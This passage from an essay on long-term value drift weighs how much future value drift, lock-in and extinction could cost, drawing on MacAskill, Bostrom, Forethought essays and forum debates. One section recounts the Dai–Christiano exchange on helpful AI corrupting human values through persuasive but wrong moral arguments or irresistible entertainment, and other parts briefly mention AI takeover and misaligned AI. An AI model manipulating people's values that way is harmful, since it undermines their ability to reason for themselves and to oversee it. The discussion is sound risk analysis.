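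The size of the loss depends on how the components of value combine. In the earlier model with ten components and no restoring force, 71% of the original value survives 100 generations if total value is the average of the components, but only 3% survives if it is their product. A society that has kept only 3% of what its ancestors cared about probably fits Ord's description of a dystopia, but one that has kept 71% doesn't.

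Drift that never stops is harder to classify. Suppose values keep changing for a million years and nobody ever gains the power to make them permanent. The catastrophe doesn't happen in any particular year, and any generation could return to its ancestors' values, though none wants to.

Whether such a society has lost its potential depends on what "potential" means. Drift gradually reduces what people have a realistic chance of doing, but not what they could do if they chose to. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, uses something like the first sense, since its definition of existential catastrophe includes evolution irrevocably eroding everything of value, even if humanity survives. Assadi's evolutionary future could end that way.

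Continuing drift might still have a point of no return, which could come long before any noticeable loss. Suppose settlers with excellent values leave for distant star systems, after which they can never again coordinate with one another. If only coordination could have stopped their values from drifting, their descendants' loss becomes unavoidable when the settlers leave, though it may take 100,000 years to appear.

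Drift followed by lock-in fits the definitions much better. Suppose values drift for three centuries, and then a world government uses AI to enforce whatever values it has by then. Most of the loss happens during those three centuries, while people could still have reversed it, and lock-in makes it permanent. If the government also has mature technology, this is what Bostrom calls a flawed realisation. The critic in the emulation thread feared the same outcome.

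### Average value and duration

Ord once equated 20 percentage points of existential risk with an 80% chance of survival. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill replied that this confuses existential risk with extinction, because people in a permanent dystopia have survived. He preferred to separate two quantities that Ord's own model multiplies together:

value of humanity's future = average value over time × duration

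If a civilisation's total value is its duration multiplied by its average value over time, lasting drift can reduce that total by lowering the average, even if the civilisation lasts just as long, whereas extinction reduces it by cutting the duration short. A civilisation that lasts a billion years at half the best possible value is then worth as much as one that lasts half a billion years at the best possible value.

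MacAskill thinks humanity will probably either die out within about a thousand years or survive for billions, so it makes sense to concentrate on drastic changes in how long it survives. But he thinks the average value of its future could fall anywhere between the worst possible (−100%) and the best (100%), so a change of a few points could matter too.

He also points out that people's moral views affect which quantity matters more. Raising the average matters more to someone who expects the future to be worthless or worse, or who thinks that another civilisation would use the same resources about as well if humans died out. Increasing the duration matters more to someone who thinks that value has a low upper limit that nearly any surviving civilisation will reach, or that survivors will probably converge on good values.

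*Beyond Existential Risk* turns this into an argument against Bostrom's principle of "maxipok", which tells people who want to do good impartially to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The essay splits the effect of an action into two parts. If *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, and the value after a catastrophe is zero, then

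change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

where 0 stands for doing nothing and 1 for taking the action. Maxipok considers only the first part.

In the essay's example, governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. This would cut the chance that terrorists wipe out humanity from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian rule, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. Removing the extinction risk is a gain of 1% (0.01 × 1), while the reduction in the future's value is a loss of 5% (1 × −0.05). Following Maxipok would mean forming the world government, although it makes things 4% worse overall.

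Likewise, a permanent 5% loss of value through drift is far too small to be an existential catastrophe, but if it were otherwise certain, preventing it would be worth as much as removing a 5% chance of extinction. Whether drift counts as an "existential risk" therefore matters less than how much value would be lost.

Bostrom replies that likely futures may be either very good or nearly worthless, with little in between. A civilisation that is good enough might keep improving until it is close to the best possible. The essay's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who could learn what is good and not care, or refuse to learn it for fear of being persuaded.

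Even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other, the future could still be anywhere between very good and worthless, because different groups may divide up space. If the people who use resources best control 30% of them, the future achieves about 30% of its possible value. If drift or competition reduces their share to 20%, the future loses a third of that value, even if no single event looks like a catastrophe.

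### How the loss depends on permanence

Suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity soon goes extinct. This lowers the expected value of the future by 5%. Suppose also that if humanity survives, there is a 50% chance of lasting drift that halves the value of everything afterwards. This removes another 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 24%, of the original value.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the result depends heavily on the word "lasting". If drift might be reversed before long, the expected loss shrinks in proportion:

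| Chance that the drift, if it happens, is permanent | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 24% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 21% | 5% |
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.24% |

The table assigns no loss to temporary drift, which is nearly correct on this timescale. If drift halved the value of 10,000 years out of a billion, and was as likely as in the example above, the expected loss would be only about two parts in a million. The drift would still matter a great deal to the people living through it.

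With these numbers, drift is a bigger problem than extinction if it has more than a 21% chance of being permanent. We can't estimate that chance from panel surveys and family studies, because they cover decades and most of what could make values permanent has not been built. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that some kind of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. But lock-in could preserve good values as well as bad ones, so this isn't an estimate of how likely permanent drift is.

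A sceptic might answer that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, even those of world wars and global dictatorships. The essay points out that this view would justify only trying to ensure that some civilisation descended from ours survives, which is not maxipok either. Preventing AI systems from replacing humans would then lose its special importance, because an AI civilisation would be descended from ours too.

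Even if the sceptic is right that attempts to influence values fade, they might fade because values keep drifting whatever anyone does. Drift could then still cause an enormous loss, but working on it would achieve nothing.

### Convergence through reflection

The loss would be smaller if people tended to arrive at good values. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), this would require most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to want to act on it.

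AI could help with the first of these. Billions of simulations could show a person what they would think after a million years of reflection from different starting points. AI advisers could also correct factual mistakes and plain errors of logic, which may cause much of today's moral disagreement.

But people who agree now may disagree more after reflecting. Two people who walk from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. People may also reject what their wiser selves would recommend. For example, someone might buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after ages of moral reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead.

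*Convergence and Compromise* argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, they may seem so strange to most people that those who learn them don't act on them. If there aren't, nothing ensures that people who start with different intuitions will agree. Even two people who wanted as much pleasure as possible could disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of brain should have them.

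Wealth might make people more generous, because money spent on oneself soon brings little extra benefit, while money spent on others can go on doing good. But so far, billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the $800 billion that their wealth of about $16 trillion might earn. Some selfish wants also have no obvious limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to own more galaxies than a rival.

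### Trade between people with different values

*Convergence and Compromise* places more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, varied life near Earth, and a small minority want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have every other galaxy they can reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wants without agreeing on what is good.

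Two groups with different values can also both get what they want in the same place. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they might create people who are both blissful and wise. Such compromises are harder when both groups care about the same thing but want it done differently. Worshippers of two gods who each demand exclusive worship may have less to offer each other than either group has to offer someone who mainly wants to protect forests.

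A good outcome requires a way to enforce agreements, which advanced AI might provide. Power also has to be spread widely enough that somebody with good values can take part in the negotiations, and a majority must not ban what a minority most wants. Groups also need some protection against threats. For example, if Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over his resources.

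Even rare threats could do great damage if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. Suppose 99% of resources produce one unit of good per unit of resources, and the other 1% go to carrying out threats and produce 100 units of bad per unit. The average value per unit of resources is then 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing.

Drift poses a further problem for trade, because only people who still hold a value will bargain for it. In the valley where people once gave bread to travellers, a single family that still cared might have paid the innkeepers to keep up the custom. Trade could therefore protect rare values, but not those that selection or forgetting has already eliminated. This is a reason to hope that trade becomes easy before much more drift happens.

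MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. Arguments like these persuaded him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. Drift need not account for most of the remaining shortfall, because he measures it against the best possible future.

### Dai and Christiano on corrupted values

In 2018, Paul Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks the operator prefers them to oranges still counts as aligned. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that the definition leaves out an important danger, which is that an AI might corrupt people's values while sincerely trying to help them.

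Machine-learning systems often behave badly in situations unlike those they were trained on, and Dai saw no reason to think human values are different. Helpful AI systems could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up. These systems could also invent irresistible entertainment or, when asked for moral advice, produce persuasive but wrong arguments.

Christiano preferred to describe the problem this way: society's values change over time, and people have preferences about how they change. Dai thought this made the problem sound too easy. Dai argued that mathematicians want true beliefs about mathematics, and don't merely want their beliefs to develop in a way they like. If there are truths about values, people could be wrong about how their values should develop, and an AI that simply followed their wishes would help them go wrong. Christiano answered that, on any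 view of values, people can be mistaken about their own preferences, and that they can want their values to converge on the truth.

Dai put the existential risk from well-meaning AI corrupting human values at more than 20%, if superhuman AI arrived within twenty subjective years. He gave a similar figure for AI with bad motives. Christiano thought work on the first problem was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on the second. Dai took this to imply a loss of only about 2%, but Christiano explained that his factor of ten described the usefulness of the work, not the amount of value at risk. Christiano never gave a figure for the total loss, so the two may have disagreed less about the size of the danger than about how much anyone could do to reduce it.

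Christiano sketched how an argument for a large loss might go. If human values are very sensitive to people's surroundings, perhaps the change in values within a single generation could reduce the value of the future by 50%, unless people would endorse the change. He thought there might be a 50% chance that AI would speed up this sort of change far more than it speeds up the understanding of how to prevent it. Several generations' worth of change could then happen before anyone knew how to stop it. If the losses compounded, three generations' worth of change would leave an eighth of the original value.

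He offered this as a version of the argument that somebody would need to defend, and noted that it depends on many claims all being true. The 50% rate of loss is also very fast. In the earlier model with ten components multiplied together, steps of 0.1 reduce expected value by about 5% in the first generation. Halving it would take steps nearly four times as large.

Christiano was less worried for two reasons. First, he thought people who cared about drift and had aligned AI could largely avoid it by separating reflection from competition. They could think and mature in isolation, at their own pace, while AI systems earned money and defended territory for them. When ready, they would take control of what the AI systems had gained. Competition could then affect the AI systems' tactics without affecting the values those systems served.

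Christiano acknowledged that Dai had found problems that could arise even if this plan worked as intended, but didn't think they were likely enough to change his priorities. For example, isolation protects people from rivals and propagandists but not from their own bad reasoning.

In the same discussion, another participant suggested that an AI could avoid drastic, irreversible actions until it understood what people valued. Dai asked how it would recognise such actions before it had that understanding. Someone who cares above all about preventing suffering might think people should devote everything to stopping the settlement of space, and would then see spending a year's resources on anything else as an irreversible mistake.

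Christiano's second reason was that most people don't care how their values change, so better knowledge of how to prevent drift might go unused. Dai drew nearly the opposite conclusion. If people don't care, the designers of AI systems will have more influence over how values change, and it is easier to persuade a few designers than everyone who will use their products.

Vladimir Nesov, who also took part, distinguished the inhabitants of a world run by AI from whoever controls the AI. He thought it could be good for the inhabitants' values to change, as long as the controllers kept the original standard for judging whether the change was good. This would prevent drift from building up, but it would also give the controllers much the same power as Lewis's conditioners.

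Dai and Christiano came closer to agreeing on staffing than on the size of the risk. Dai estimated that about twenty people worked full-time on AI motives and nobody on corrupted values, so even a problem a tenth as large would deserve two people. Christiano agreed that a ratio of about ten to one was reasonable.

### Whether preventing one catastrophe only delays the loss

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI, has used value drift to question how much is at stake in making AI safe. He argues that drift happens wherever there is variation and selection, so even if the first generation of advanced AI systems shares human values, later generations may not. If those values are going to disappear anyway, giving them to the first generation only delays the loss. He thinks the delay could still be very important, but that people shouldn't think of it as saving 10⁵⁰ lives.

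He didn't think there was an easy solution. A strict global regime might be able to stop cultural, biological and artificial evolution, but he thought such a regime could be worse than drift.

One critic compared Barnett's argument to telling Alice, a ten-year-old about to be hit by a car, that her life isn't really at stake because she will be a different person in twenty years. Barnett replied that growing up is much less bad than dying, whereas extreme drift could be about as bad as an AI catastrophe. Another critic changed the story so that Alice is told she will eventually die of something else. Barnett replied that Alice should then be ninety instead of ten. A ninety-year-old has less life left to lose, so the argument depends on how long good values would last if people avoided the AI catastrophe.

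Another critic doubted that drift would continue at all, because whoever controlled the most computing power and the strongest weapons could let people argue freely about culture but intervene if their values moved too far. Barnett replied that selection also acts on those in control. This is right if their AI systems copy themselves imperfectly or compete with one another, but much less convincing if they can copy their values exactly and have no serious rivals.

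Barnett's conclusion also requires drift to be almost certain. Suppose that good values would survive for only 10,000 years of a possible billion. Preventing an AI catastrophe then saves about one part in 100,000 of the future's value. But if there is a 10% chance that people find a way to keep good values permanently, preventing the catastrophe saves about 10% of that value in expectation. So even someone who thinks good values will probably be lost to drift has a strong reason to prevent the catastrophe.

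In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett gives a separate reason for doubting that AI with different values would be a disaster. He considers the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He strongly disagrees with many humans but respects their autonomy, and he would try to treat an advanced AI the same way. On this view, little of value might be lost if AI values replaced human ones, and the same might be true of drift among humans. This will not reassure someone who cares about particular human values rather than about satisfying whatever preferences exist.

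### How people have set priorities

In 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held an online debate called Existential Choices, about whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which people survive.

One argument for improving the future was that few people work on it. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay more than $3 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills them all, so one can expect governments to take extinction seriously once they see the danger. But hardly anyone would pay to improve how people use distant galaxies. Other participants objected that officials chose the $10 million figure to compare small safety measures, and that it is weak evidence of what a government would spend to prevent a catastrophe.

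The main argument on the other side was that extinction is certain to last, while attempts to improve values may fade. Participants disagreed about whether lock-in this century was more likely than extinction. One said that, viewed cynically, efforts to change humanity's long-term course are attempts by people with certain values to take power in the distant future. The same criticism applies to preventing drift, since anyone who does it has to choose which values to protect.

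Since then, longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, seem to have become less focused on extinction. Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, suggests several reasons. AI systems have turned out to understand human goals better than many people expected, which makes totally alien AI seem less likely. AI has also advanced slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to use it to seize power, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt.

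Hutchinson isn't sure how much of this shift the evidence justifies. She still suspects that the effects of most actions fade over centuries, and that people may be following a change in mood. But she concedes that an unrecognisable future could make values much easier to lock in than ever before.

In a reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars at less than 1%, and the chance of one that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50%. The gap is so large partly because an AI that took over would probably still settle space, and if a plague killed everyone, another intelligent species would probably evolve. The first figure is therefore not an estimate of how likely humans are to survive, and much of the 50% could come from AI takeover, which would replace human values suddenly rather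 than through gradual drift.

Another commenter argued that preventing extinction has the same weakness as preventing drift if the danger keeps returning. Suppose humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction every century forever. Its expected future is then about 100 centuries, and eliminating this century's risk adds only about one more. Preventing extinction now has an enormous effect on the long-term future only if the risk later falls to almost nothing. Settling many star systems might reduce the risk that far, but it might also preserve the settlers' values and institutions.

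MacAskill also reported a survey from a February 2026 meeting on existential security. The 16 respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second, and biological risks fifth. The sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. Value drift itself was not among the nine areas they ranked, but two areas close to it tied for third: governance after the arrival of AGI, and AI's effects on how people reason and make decisions together.
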